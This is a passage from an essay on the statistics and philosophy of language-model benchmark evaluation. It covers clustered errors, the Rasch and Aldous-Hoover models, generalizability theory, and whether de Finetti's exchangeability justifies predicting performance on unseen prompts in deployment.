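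Suppose 100 questions come in 20 clusters of five, and the model gets all five right in 16 clusters and all five wrong in the other four. The score is 80%, and the usual standard error is 4 points. The clustered formula gives 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent questions. If answers within clusters were unrelated, the extra sum in the clustered formula would be close to zero.

Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

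| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Clustering reduces RACE-H's precision only slightly, so an evaluator can't infer the size of the correction from the presence of clusters alone and has to calculate it.

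She also has to decide what counts as a cluster, which again determines the population the score refers to. If the clusters are passages, the error bar covers new passages of the same sort. If she used MMLU's subjects as clusters for Gemma 2 9B, the standard error of its subject average would be about 2 points, roughly what the layered model implies. If she used the four domains as clusters, she would have only four independent draws, far too few for the formula to be reliable.

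### Tables of models by items

The scores of several models on the same benchmark form a table, where X_ij is the score of model i on item j. The table is *separately exchangeable* if reordering the rows and, independently, the columns leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The same column reordering must apply to every model, because column j is the same item for all of them.

When a benchmark's questions are arranged with one subject per row, one can shuffle the questions within each row separately, since the third algebra question has no particular connection to the third law question. *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) calls this symmetry *row exchangeability* and notes that it implies separate exchangeability, but not the reverse.

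David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently found the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for tables. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) gives it in this form for an infinite, separately exchangeable table:

X_ij = F(U_i, V_j, W_ij)

where the two sides have the same joint distribution. The U_i, V_j and W_ij are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. U_i belongs to the model, V_j to the item, and W_ij to that model's attempt at that item. F is a random function, drawn once for the whole table, and plays the part of the directing measure.

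For right-or-wrong scores, this means that model i succeeds on item j with a probability g(U_i, V_j), and W_ij decides the outcome like the throw of a die. Averaging over items gives the model's success rate,

θ_i = ∫ g(U_i, v) dv

Although this resembles the formula θ = ∫ f dQ, with V in the place of a task, the theorem does not supply a latent distribution over tasks. V_j is only a label for whatever about the item affects the scores, and its uniform distribution is a convention. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* notes that other distributions work equally well if F changes to match. If 70% of items are recall questions, values of V below 0.7 can stand for recall, but the table of scores can't distinguish recall from another kind of question that produces the same pattern.

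Separate exchangeability also requires the models to be exchangeable. An evaluator who knows that one model is a larger, newer version of another will not accept this assumption. She can instead keep the models fixed and treat only the items as exchangeable. With six models, each item then yields a column of six right-or-wrong scores, and de Finetti's ordinary theorem lets her treat the columns as independent draws from an unknown distribution over the 64 possible patterns.

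This weaker assumption is enough for comparing models. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each item and computing the standard error from the differences. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, his formula halves the variance of the gap compared with treating the two scores as unrelated. (His worked example says that it falls by a third, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

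### The Rasch model and repeated attempts

The *Rasch model*, from the theory of educational tests, is a simple case of the Aldous–Hoover formula. It gives every model an ability a_i and every item a difficulty b_j, and sets

g = 1 / (1 + exp(b_j − a_i))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Abilities are functions of the U_i, and difficulties are functions of the V_j. Given the abilities and difficulties, all the scores are independent.

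As *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) explains, the row and column totals contain all the information about abilities and difficulties under the Rasch model. Two language models with 80 right answers each on the same 100 items therefore get the same estimated ability, even if one fails the hardest 20 and the other fails 20 easy ones. All tables of 0s and 1s with the same totals are equally probable under the model, so one can test it by generating many such tables and checking whether the real one is unusual. In one set of human test data, this method gave evidence that a single Rasch model didn't fit men and women together. An evaluator could use it to test whether one set of difficulties fits two families of language models.

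Statistical models with latent capabilities and difficulties can reveal more about a benchmark than its average score. NIST fitted such models to the results of its 22 language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the language models. Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard had nearly the same average score, about 83%, but a single θ of 0.83 would hide a difference between them. The language models' results varied more between questions, and were more consistent on each question, for word problems about simple tables than for judging whether arguments are valid.

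The simplest version of the Rasch model does not fit repeated attempts well. If several language models each try every item five times, and the success probability depends only on ability and difficulty, then the number of successes in each cell of the table, for one language model on one item, should follow a *binomial* distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a biased coin. Buran and Čadek tested this in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, using AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. The fit improved markedly when they let each cell have its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the Rasch value, with a single parameter κ controlling how tightly it clusters there.

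The resulting beta-binomial distribution is de Finetti's formula applied to the attempts in one cell, with a beta distribution for F. A first success therefore makes a second more likely. If the two parameters of the beta distribution add up to κ, the variance of the number of successes in r attempts is 1 + (r − 1)/(κ + 1) times the binomial variance, which is three times the binomial variance for five attempts and κ = 1.

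In Buran and Čadek's data, the rankings under the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Evaluators could therefore ignore the problem if they only want a ranking, but not if they want to know whether two adjacent models in it really differ.

Other data show the same pattern. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws in software. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model predicted held-out results better than the binomial version, by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21). Adding a parameter for how sharply each flaw separates strong systems from weak ones did not improve the predictions. UK AISI also found that a beta-binomial model fitted agents' results on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks, better than a binomial one.

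### Correlated prompts and the random-sample assumption

Some researchers have taken correlations in such tables as evidence that benchmark items are not a random sample. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied four benchmarks with between 8 and 14 language models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They listed the models' scores on each prompt and measured how similar these lists were for every pair of prompts. For comparison, they shuffled the scores among the prompts separately for each model, which keeps every model's average but breaks any connection between models.

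The real lists formed clearer clusters than the shuffled ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CommonsenseQA scored 0.61 before shuffling and 0.29 after, and ANLI, a test of logical inference, scored 0.52 and 0.21. Several measures of similarity also differed significantly. Siska and colleagues conclude that performance on different prompts is correlated, contrary to the usual assumption that prompts are representative samples from some target distribution.

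The conclusion does not follow, because shared difficulty alone would produce the same result. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each item, writing a question that every model can answer if it lands heads and one that no model can answer if it lands tails. The items are independent draws, but any two have either identical or opposite lists of scores, so the lists form two perfect clusters. After each model's scores are shuffled separately across items, two items agree for only about half the models, and the clusters disappear. The test therefore detects that the same items are hard for different models, not that the items depend on each other.

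One of the measures, the average Hamming similarity, cannot detect even that. It is the share of models that score alike on two prompts, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Shuffling a model's scores across prompts doesn't change the number of pairs on which it scores alike, so the average is the same for every shuffle. Its reported p-values, 0.52 to 0.60 on three benchmarks, are therefore meaningless.

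No test that ignores the order of the prompts can show that they are not exchangeable, because shuffling the prompts would make them exchangeable and leave the similarities between them unchanged.

Siska and colleagues also applied 100,000 sets of random weights to the prompts, an experiment that bears more directly on the latent distribution. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, a summarization test. Random weights would cause most of this variation on any benchmark of that size. For 1,200 independent items and a model that is right 60% of the time, the weighted score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest scores in 100,000 draws differ by about 12 points. On ANLI, the two best models changed places in about half the draws, which mainly shows that they were nearly tied.

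Weights based on clusters of prompts are more informative because they favour some kinds of prompt deliberately. With these, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. A deliberate change of mix can also move scores much further than random weights, which spread themselves over all kinds of prompt and rarely favour one. In the invented medical example, the move from exam questions to the clinic's questions costs the model 20 points. Siska and colleagues are therefore right that there is no single correct distribution and that it depends on the use, even though their correlations don't show it. (An evaluator who knows the mix of prompts in real use can choose weights to match.)

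They also tried to explain the clusters. Prompts with similar meanings had similar scores only on the summarization test. On ANLI, the wording of the prompts did not explain the clusters, but people's notes on why a model made mistakes (for example, that it could not do arithmetic) did.

This is a problem for methods that use similarity of meaning to find related items in benchmarks without labelled groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and add the groups to a hierarchical model. This reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts. It may help less on a benchmark like ANLI, where a model can fail on prompts about quite different topics for the same reason.

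### Generalizability theory

Besides different items, an evaluator might have chosen another wording, another judge to score the answers, or another set of tools around the model. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, treats all such choices together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a theory of how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would accept equally.

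The researcher must first decide which conditions are *random*, meaning that they stand for others of the same kind, and which are *fixed*. If she will only use one judge, she should treat that judge as fixed. She then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each kind of condition and from their combinations, and projects how reliable an average would be with more items, judges or runs.

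Calling a condition random is a judgement of exchangeability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* says so for repeated runs and for variants of a prompt. It accepts variants as exchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method the same. Averaging over more variants reduces their share of the error. It doesn't reduce the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. The evaluator can examine that effect only by repeating the analysis with another method.

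*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. It describes a score as the sum of effects for the system, the item, the judge, every combination of these three, and the individual run. An item that is hard for every system does not affect the ranking, but a judge that favours one system's style does, and adding items won't correct this because the same judge scores all of them.

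The *generalizability coefficient* G is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects stable differences between systems. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j)

where σ²_s is the variance between systems, σ²_si and σ²_sj measure how much systems' relative standing changes with the item and with the judge, and n_i and n_j are the numbers of items and judges. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points between systems, 40 points for systems and items, and 4 points for systems and judges. With 1,000 items and one judge, G is 0.59. Ten times as many items raise it to 0.61, and three more judges raise it to 0.82.

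A low G is a particular concern when someone wants one number for a model's safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, software that wraps a model and may split a task among several calls to it. Across the 60,112 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold explained 0.5%.

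Scaffolds have a small effect on average but large effects on particular models. A scaffold that divides each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy items by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, with a different scoring method, also changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks tested. An item includes its scoring rule, so the multiple-choice and open-ended versions are different items, and these results are a good reason not to treat them as exchangeable.

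For a composite of the four safety benchmarks, Gringras estimated a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The composite might therefore rank the models by general safety quite well, or it might provide almost no information about which are safer. The interval is this wide despite 60,000 answers because G depends on the variance between models, and there were only six of them. Another 60,000 answers from the same models on the same benchmarks would leave it nearly as wide. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same observation about its own data, in which the error terms are estimated from tens of thousands of observations, but the variance between systems has only as many degrees of freedom as the number of systems minus one.

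## The argument from exchangeability to unseen prompts

Clustered errors and generalizability coefficients describe how scores vary among items, subjects or judges that an evaluator already regards as alike. They don't explain why a score should guide her expectations about prompts nobody has tested. Exchangeability seems to supply a reason, through an argument with four premises:

1. The evaluator judges the model's scores on the benchmark items exchangeable.
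2. She judges that these scores could be the start of an endless exchangeable sequence.
3. The prompts that the model meets in use belong to that same sequence.
4. Her prior opinion leaves room to learn from the scores.

Therefore, the frequency of right answers on the benchmark should guide her expectations about new prompts.

De Finetti's theorem proves one step of the argument. If premises 1 and 2 hold, her probabilities for the scores are a mixture of independent draws, with some distribution F over success rates. The result holds approximately for a long finite list.

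The word "should" in the conclusion has two readings. On the conditional reading, an evaluator who holds all four opinions would be inconsistent if she ignored the score. On the categorical reading, the score is good evidence about new prompts, whatever anyone's opinions are. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs the categorical reading, because it wants to know how the model will perform, not whether the vendor's opinions are consistent.

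Premise 4 is the easiest to satisfy, because an evaluator meets it by spreading F over the whole interval, but the argument needs it. In *The Role of Randomization in Inference* (1982), the statistician Dennis Lindley writes that if the last 20 births in a maternity unit were all boys, his probability that the next is a boy would be a little over 0.51. If 20 tosses of a thumb tack all landed point up, his probability that the next one does too would be nearly 1. The data are the same, but he knows that the long-run share of male births is stable at around 51% and knows nothing comparable about tacks. De Finetti himself wrote, in a remark that Fritz and colleagues quote, that "nothing obliges us" to put the probability of heads close to the frequency observed so far.

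The generalisation comes from premise 3, as a much simpler theorem in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Probabilism and Induction* shows. Suppose an evaluator learns that 80 of 100 answers were right, but not which ones, and that she now has the same expected score for each of those 100 items and for the next prompt. The 100 expected scores must add up to 80, so each is 0.8, and so is the one for the next prompt. Jeffrey's "estimation theorem" doesn't require exchangeability, an endless sequence or F. It requires only the judgement that an untested prompt should get the same estimate as a tested one. De Finetti's theorem adds a measure of how confident she should be, but the prediction still depends on the same kind of judgement.

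### What the evaluator knows about the items

Suppose an evaluator has 100 items in sealed envelopes. She knows that half are arithmetic and half are law, but not which are which, and she is sure that the model gets 95% of arithmetic and 65% of law questions right. To her, the model has an 80% chance of getting any given item right. The scores are also exchangeable for her, so "item 1 right, item 100 wrong" has the same probability as "item 1 wrong, item 100 right".

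She then learns that items 1 to 50 are arithmetic and items 51 to 100 are law. The first pattern now has probability 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33, and the second has probability 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.03. The first is now about ten times as probable as the second, although nobody has changed an item or run the model. Exchangeability is therefore a property of someone's probabilities, given what she knows, not of the benchmark.

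Information can also restore the symmetry, for instance if she learns that someone has since shuffled the items.

The lost symmetry changes the predictions. Suppose a second evaluator starts with no opinion about either subject, and the model gets 48 of the 50 arithmetic items and 32 of the 50 law items right. If she treats all 100 scores as exchangeable and uses a uniform F, she gives the next answer a 79.4% chance of being right. If she treats only the scores within each subject as exchangeable, with a separate uniform F for each, she gives a new arithmetic question 94% and a new law question 63%. The pooled figure is reasonable if she can't see the next prompt, but if she can see that it is a law question, using 79.4% ignores that information.

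The statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised a similar objection in 1972, when Lindley and Adrian Smith proposed exchangeable priors for groups such as schools. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) reports that he asked whether such a prior was realistic when records showed that schools differ widely and that students of different backgrounds perform differently. Schools can differ by any amount and still be exchangeable for someone who doesn't know which ones are better, but not for someone who has read records showing which ones are.

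Premise 1 can hold even though an evaluator has usually read her benchmark and no two items have the same wording. Lindley requires only that she recognise no subset of the units that differs in a way that might reasonably affect the outcome. Two multiplication problems with different digits can meet this requirement. But what she recognises depends on her expertise. Someone who knows the model well may know that it does badly on double negatives or long tables, and will see groups where a novice sees 100 similar questions, so premise 1 is harder to accept the more an evaluator knows about the model.

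Some writers regard that ignorance as sufficient. The psychologist Tommaso Costa calls exchangeability a "rational default assumption" in the absence of temporal or causal structure, but also concedes in *From exchangeability to rational belief* that the assumption is rational only in environments that truly have the symmetry. The concession is correct, so the default cannot support the categorical reading, because not knowing of any difference between benchmark items and users' prompts is not evidence that there is none.

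### Whether new prompts belong to the same sequence

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as moving from a population or sample to a new individual. Either de Finetti's exchangeability or R. A. Fisher's idea of a subpopulation can connect the two. Lindley asks whether a patient is exchangeable with the people in a medical trial. For a benchmark, the new individual is a future user's prompt.

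Lindley shows how much depends on the answer with an example from his paper with Novick. A trial gives 40 patients a treatment and 40 a placebo.

| | Treatment | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 12 of 30 died (40%) | 3 of 10 died (30%) |
| Women | 8 of 10 died (80%) | 21 of 30 died (70%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 died (50%) | 24 of 40 died (60%) |

The treatment looks beneficial overall, but both men and women who received it had a higher death rate than those who did not. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the treated patients were men, who were less likely to die than women whether or not they were treated.

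If nobody recorded the patients' sex, an analyst could reasonably judge the 40 treated patients exchangeable and imagine the sequence continuing forever, with doctors choosing patients in the same way. De Finetti's theorem would then apply, and her forecast of about 50% deaths among future treated patients would be sound. But someone who reads the results and then decides whether to take the treatment is not part of that sequence. If men and women are equally likely to take it, the expected death rate is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%, against 50% for the placebo, so the treatment is worse for this group even though it looked better in the trial.

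The same thing can happen to a company that compares two language models on its own logs after sending most of the easy prompts to one of them. If the deaths in the table were wrong answers, the company would choose the worse model based on those figures. Premises 1, 2 and 4 can therefore all be true, and supported by plenty of data, while the conclusion is false.

*Learning and Projectibility* states a related condition, that a Bayesian can apply exchangeability in de Finetti's manner only if persuaded that the experimental environment is stationary. Users of language models change what they ask, and companies change the models' instructions and tools. Premise 3 can also fail because of how someone selected the items, because they were written to defeat a model, or because they leaked into its training data.

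An evaluator who doubts premise 3 can weaken it instead of giving it up. Suppose she thinks the success rate in use will differ from the benchmark's by an unknown amount, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 80 right answers in 100, her uncertainty about the benchmark's own success rate is about 4 points, so her uncertainty about the rate in use is √(4² + 10²), or roughly 10.8 points. Even with 10,000 items, her uncertainty about the rate in use would still be about 10 points. This assumption is more believable than exact exchangeability, but she can't get the 10-point figure from the benchmark and would need other evidence, such as a record of how earlier models' scores compared with their results in use.

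### The charge of circularity

Premise 3 invites David Hume's objection to inferring the unobserved from the observed. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of bread, whose past power to nourish seems to justify expecting the same of the next similar piece. Hume asked what justifies this expectation. We can't prove by logic alone that the unobserved will resemble the observed, and appealing to the past success of such inferences would assume what we are trying to justify. The argument from exchangeability appears to be circular in the same way, since premise 3 already treats untested prompts as relevantly like tested ones.

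If F is uniform, as in Pólya's urn, a right answer on item 1 raises the probability of a right answer on item 101 from 1/2 to 2/3. So before running the benchmark, the evaluator has already decided how much a success on one item will raise her expectations for another, and what she will forecast after every possible pattern of 100 answers. The results determine which of these forecasts she uses, but they give no independent support to the rule she used to make them.

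Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a further difficulty. Thorn and Schurz (2024) define an object as *grue* if it is green and examined before a time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t has been green, and therefore also grue. If we expect the next emerald to be green because the earlier ones were, why not expect it to be grue, and hence blue? Sober's *No Model, No Inference* separates this question about the next emerald from the question about all emeralds, and an evaluator needs to answer only the first.

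The exact counterpart for benchmark scores is a *flipped score*, which equals the ordinary score on items 1 to 100 but is reversed from item 101 onwards, so that a wrong answer earns 1 and a right answer 0. The two kinds of score are identical on the benchmark, with 80 ones each. Suppose one evaluator judges the ordinary scores infinitely exchangeable and another judges the flipped scores infinitely exchangeable, both with a uniform F. After seeing the benchmark, the first gives a 79.4% chance to a right answer on item 101. The second gives a 79.4% chance to a flipped score of 1, which means a wrong answer, and so only a 20.6% chance to a right one. Both evaluators' judgments are coherent, and de Finetti's theorem applies to both.

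A person can stay neutral by accepting both symmetries only in a trivial case. If the ordinary scores are infinitely exchangeable, the covariance between items 1 and 101 is Var(θ). Flipping one of the two scores changes the covariance to −Var(θ). Covariances in an infinitely exchangeable sequence can't be negative, so Var(θ) must be zero. The two items must also have the same expected score after the flip, so θ = 1 − θ, which makes θ equal to ½. Anyone who accepts both symmetries must therefore be certain that every answer is the toss of a fair coin, and so learns nothing from the benchmark. Calling scores exchangeable in any useful sense means favouring one way of describing them over another, and the theorem provides no basis for that choice.

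### Rival descriptions of a benchmark

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Brett Reynolds (2026) grants that no one expects a model to start failing at item 101 because of its number, but argues that evaluators face the same problem with ordinary descriptions. Reynolds considers a model that does well on legal questions whose source texts come with the prompt. Its successes could be described as general legal reasoning, answering legal questions from supplied text, or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scored items equally well, but they lead to different expectations about how the model would handle a request for a memo that requires finding current law and comparing authorities. More items written to the same rule might never distinguish between these descriptions.

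Each description puts the tested items into a different longer sequence. The memo belongs to a sequence of legal reasoning tasks, but not to one of questions with supplied text. The scores alone don't determine which sequence is right.

Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have used successfully in past predictions, which he called *entrenched*. Reynolds lists four sources of support for extending a result: sampling the target cases directly, varying features that might change the result, using background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the study with new systems, sites or kinds of task. An evaluator who suspects that the model depends on supplied text can remove the text and check whether the result changes. This doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, but it can rule out a particular rival explanation, which is usually what someone deciding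 whether to use a model needs.

Reynolds also argues that well-supported steps need not add up to a well-supported argument. He writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that there is enough support for inference C for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that makes the step C₁ and then the step C₂. Exchangeability provides a simple instance. An evaluator may have good reasons to treat the benchmark scores as exchangeable with one another, and equally good reasons to treat the scores on users' prompts as exchangeable with one another. Nothing follows about the combined list. The two groups may have unrelated success rates, as two unlike coins do.

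A chain of inference can fail because the studies it combines examine different things. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of questions about supplied text correctly and a separate study in which lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a search tool. Both percentages are accurate, but if the tool also overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos are defective. Reynolds therefore asks whether two studies match in the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

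A chain can also fail when all five match. Suppose a strong model makes 10 defective drafts in 100 and a weak one makes 40, and that reviewers catch 90% of all these defects. It is tempting to conclude that review leaves 1 defective memo in 100 for the strong model and 4 for the weak one. But suppose the weak model's defects are all invented citations, which reviewers always catch, while the strong model's are missing cases, which they catch half the time. Reviewers then catch 45 of the 50 defects, which is 90% as stated, yet the strong model ends up with 5 defective memos and the weak one with none. The numbers are invented, but the structure is Reynolds's. If B is the benchmark result, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo, the forecast requires

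P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The review study gives only P(Z | D), which can replace P(Z | D, B) if the review outcome Z is independent of the benchmark result B given the state of the draft D.

Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity already have room for this point, so the principle is more a check on arguments than a new finding. Anyone who defends the categorical reading needs separate evidence for premise 3, however good the evidence for exchangeability within the benchmark. The principle doesn't show that any particular chain fails.

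### Replies from de Finetti and the statisticians

De Finetti did not think he had refuted Hume. Suppes's *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* quotes him as writing that Hume had formulated the question correctly. In a 1974 preface, excerpted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*, he traced his basic ideas to Locke, Berkeley and, above all, Hume. He reversed the usual order of justification by holding that probability theory stands on its own and that inductive reasoning derives from it. He meant the theorem to describe coherent learning, not to justify the initial opinions.

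This fully answers the charge of circularity on the conditional reading, where the premises report what an evaluator thinks and the argument is not flawed because its conclusion was implicit in them. It does not answer the charge on the categorical reading. The evaluator with the flipped scores is as coherent as anyone else, but a hospital that followed her advice would reject a good model.

Jeffrey tries to go further by answering an objector who says that, if consistency is the only rule, one might as well pick a number and believe it. He replies that people can't form beliefs that way, because in forming an opinion they mostly aim at the truth. His example is guessing a stranger's weight by finding someone of similar build and weighing that person. Reading the scale and judging that two people are alike are both skills, though fewer people have the second. The judgement is also open to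 revision. If the guesser was sure that both people weighed between 155 and 175 pounds, and the scale shows 120, she may decide that they weren't so similar after all.

I don't think this defeats the objection, but it does make premise 3 something we can examine.

An evaluator could build a track record by stating in advance how closely a benchmark resembles a given use, then comparing the benchmark scores with the results in that use. If her judgements of similarity proved accurate, other people could treat her later ones as evidence, as they do a good forecaster's opinions.

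Statisticians have a different reply, that everyone must judge whether unseen cases are similar to observed ones. In *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) hold that judgements of similarity are more primitive than judgements of probability and are central to all statistical work, even without a probability model. If so, Miller's super-population has no advantage over exchangeability here, because someone who assumes that the items are draws from a population must still judge that future prompts come from it too.

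Draper and colleagues ask how far judgements of similarity can rest on data and how far they must rest on "pure faith". For a benchmark, the division is fairly clear. An evaluator can check whether scores drift along the list or differ between subjects, but she cannot learn from those scores whether untested prompts resemble the items. Without results from actual use, she has only background knowledge to judge that by. Lindley similarly calls exchangeability a personal judgement. He accepts that two people may analyse the same experiment differently, and says that only extended experimentation can bring them to agree.

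### A distribution over every possible prompt

One might try to secure premise 3 by extending the sequence to include all prompts. We can always define a probability distribution over all possible prompts and declare that both benchmark items and users' prompts come from it.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) reject this move in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that, for open-ended conversation, defining a probability measure over all possible inputs does not provide an empirically justified model of deployment. Later inputs may depend on the user's choices, the model's own replies, the interface and the surrounding workflow, and the conversation so far can't identify the process that produces them. If nobody can justify the assumptions connecting the tests to future use, a benchmark average is not a guarantee for that use.

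A single task distribution Q is particularly hard to justify when prompts depend on the model's replies. Suppose every user starts with an easy question and asks a hard one only if the first answer was right. A model that gets 90% of easy questions right will receive 90 hard questions for every 100 easy ones, so 47% of its prompts are hard. If a model gets only 50% of easy questions right, 33% of its prompts are hard. The response rule f therefore helps determine Q, and no single distribution of prompts describes the use of both models.

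An evaluator can fix the problem in this example by treating whole conversations as the observations. Conversations with different users may well be exchangeable even though the prompts within each one are not. But a benchmark of single prompts contains no conversations, so she would have to collect new data.

The objection is strong against the categorical reading when a model is open to any request. It has no force against the conditional reading, because de Finetti's evaluator may hold any coherent opinion about future conversations. It is also weaker for narrow uses, since a bounded workflow may permit a defensible model, as Mukundan and colleagues recognise. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm in Ontario that would allow a system to handle only two kinds of employment question, in English, with the relevant facts supplied. An evaluator could define that population of requests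 quite precisely and examine them.

### Random selection from actual use

The most effective reply is to draw a random sample of the prompts that matter, which removes the need to judge the prompts exchangeable or choose a latent distribution F. Suppose a hospital logs 20,000 prompts in a month, picks 1,000 at random, and has experts score the model's answers. By the inequality for sampling without replacement, the score on the sample is within 4.2 points of the score on the whole month's prompts with probability at least 95%.

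Random selection also makes the flipped scores very unlikely, but only for prompts on the list. Suppose a list contains 200 prompts, and the model gets 80 right among the 100 that the evaluator tests but only 20 right among the rest, for a total of 100. If the evaluator chose her 100 at random, and the choice didn't affect the answers, the probability that she would find 80 or more right answers is less than one in 10¹⁷. This fits the view in *On Projecting Grue* that to ask which predicates to project is to ask in what ways a sample is random. The first 100 items of a benchmark are not a random sample of a user's prompts, just as the emeralds examined before t were not a random sample of emeralds from all times.

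Lindley disagrees about the value of randomness, which he considers irrelevant once the data have been collected. He thinks a good design needs only to be *haphazard*, meaning that the experimenter judges it unconnected with anything that might affect the results. He points out that careful experimenters inspect a random allocation and draw another if it looks unbalanced, and asks why they don't simply choose a balanced one. This may be right for an evaluator working alone, but people who read benchmark results seldom know the evaluator or share her judgement of what is haphazard. Lindley himself calls such judgements personal, so readers have a good reason to prefer a procedure that doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgement.

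Goodman's objection and the charge of circularity therefore fail against an inference from a random sample to the list it came from. This doesn't support the benchmark, however, because direct evidence from the place of use bypasses the inference from benchmark to use and leaves it as doubtful as before. Reynolds calls this relation *replacement*. For example, a hospital that has scored a model's answers to 1,000 of its own prompts no longer needs to ask whether exam questions resemble those prompts.

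The hospital must still consider next month's prompts, which could not have been in the sample. To apply the result to them, it must assume that they resemble last month's, which is a narrower version of premise 3. This narrower assumption is easier to defend because the users, the interface and the kind of work are mostly the same, and the hospital can check it by drawing a new sample every month.

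## Curated test sets and correction by weights

Unlike the hospital, which draws its monthly samples at random, benchmark makers rarely choose items by chance. They balance topics, remove near-copies and look for tasks that current models find hard. This *curation* changes the task distribution, often so much that the benchmark score is far from the deployment score.

Suppose 90% of a model's tasks in deployment are easy, and it succeeds on 95% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it succeeds on 30%. Its deployment score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. An evaluator makes a challenging benchmark by filtering tasks from this stream, keeping 60% of the hard tasks but only 5% of the easy ones. Out of every 1,000 tasks, 60 hard and 45 easy tasks remain. Hard tasks then make up 57% of the benchmark, and the same model scores about 58% on it.

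If c(t) is the chance that the filter keeps task t, the task distribution changes from Q to

Q_kept(t) = c(t) Q(t) / Σ c(u) Q(u)

where the sum runs over all tasks u. De Finetti's theorem applies to the filtered tasks as well as it did to the unfiltered ones. If the evaluator judges the tasks in use infinitely exchangeable, and the filter treats each task separately by the same rule, then the survivors are infinitely exchangeable too. After 579 right answers in 1,000, she can sensibly forecast about 58% for the next task that passes the filter. As a forecast for the next user's prompt, 58% is about 31 points too low. The items are exchangeable with one another but not with the prompts in use, so premise 3 fails while premises 1 and 2 hold.

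### Quotas and duplicates

A topic quota fixes how many items of each kind a benchmark contains. With a quota of 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, chosen at random within each kind, the model in the example would score 62.5%. The scores are exchangeable within each kind, and shuffling makes the whole list exchangeable, but only as a finite list. An easy item may also be exchangeable with the easy prompts that users send. Quotas are therefore simple to correct for, since the evaluator knows the benchmark's mix exactly and only has to find out the mix of easy and hard prompts that users send.

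Removing duplicates has a similar effect, even though it seems harmless. Suppose the 90 easy requests in every 100 come from ten templates, each used nine times with different details, while the ten hard requests have nothing in common. If an evaluator keeps one request from each template and all the hard requests, the test set has ten easy and ten hard tasks, and the model again scores 62.5%. Once shuffled, these tasks are exchangeable with one another, like draws without replacement, even though no two are alike. But they are not exchangeable with users' prompts, most of which repeat a template.

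*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes the same conflict in a company's internal language-model platform, which receives about 100,000 queries a month, most built from a small set of templates. Uniform random sampling preserved the mix of requests but included many near-duplicates. Two methods that favour variety distorted the mix of services the requests came from.

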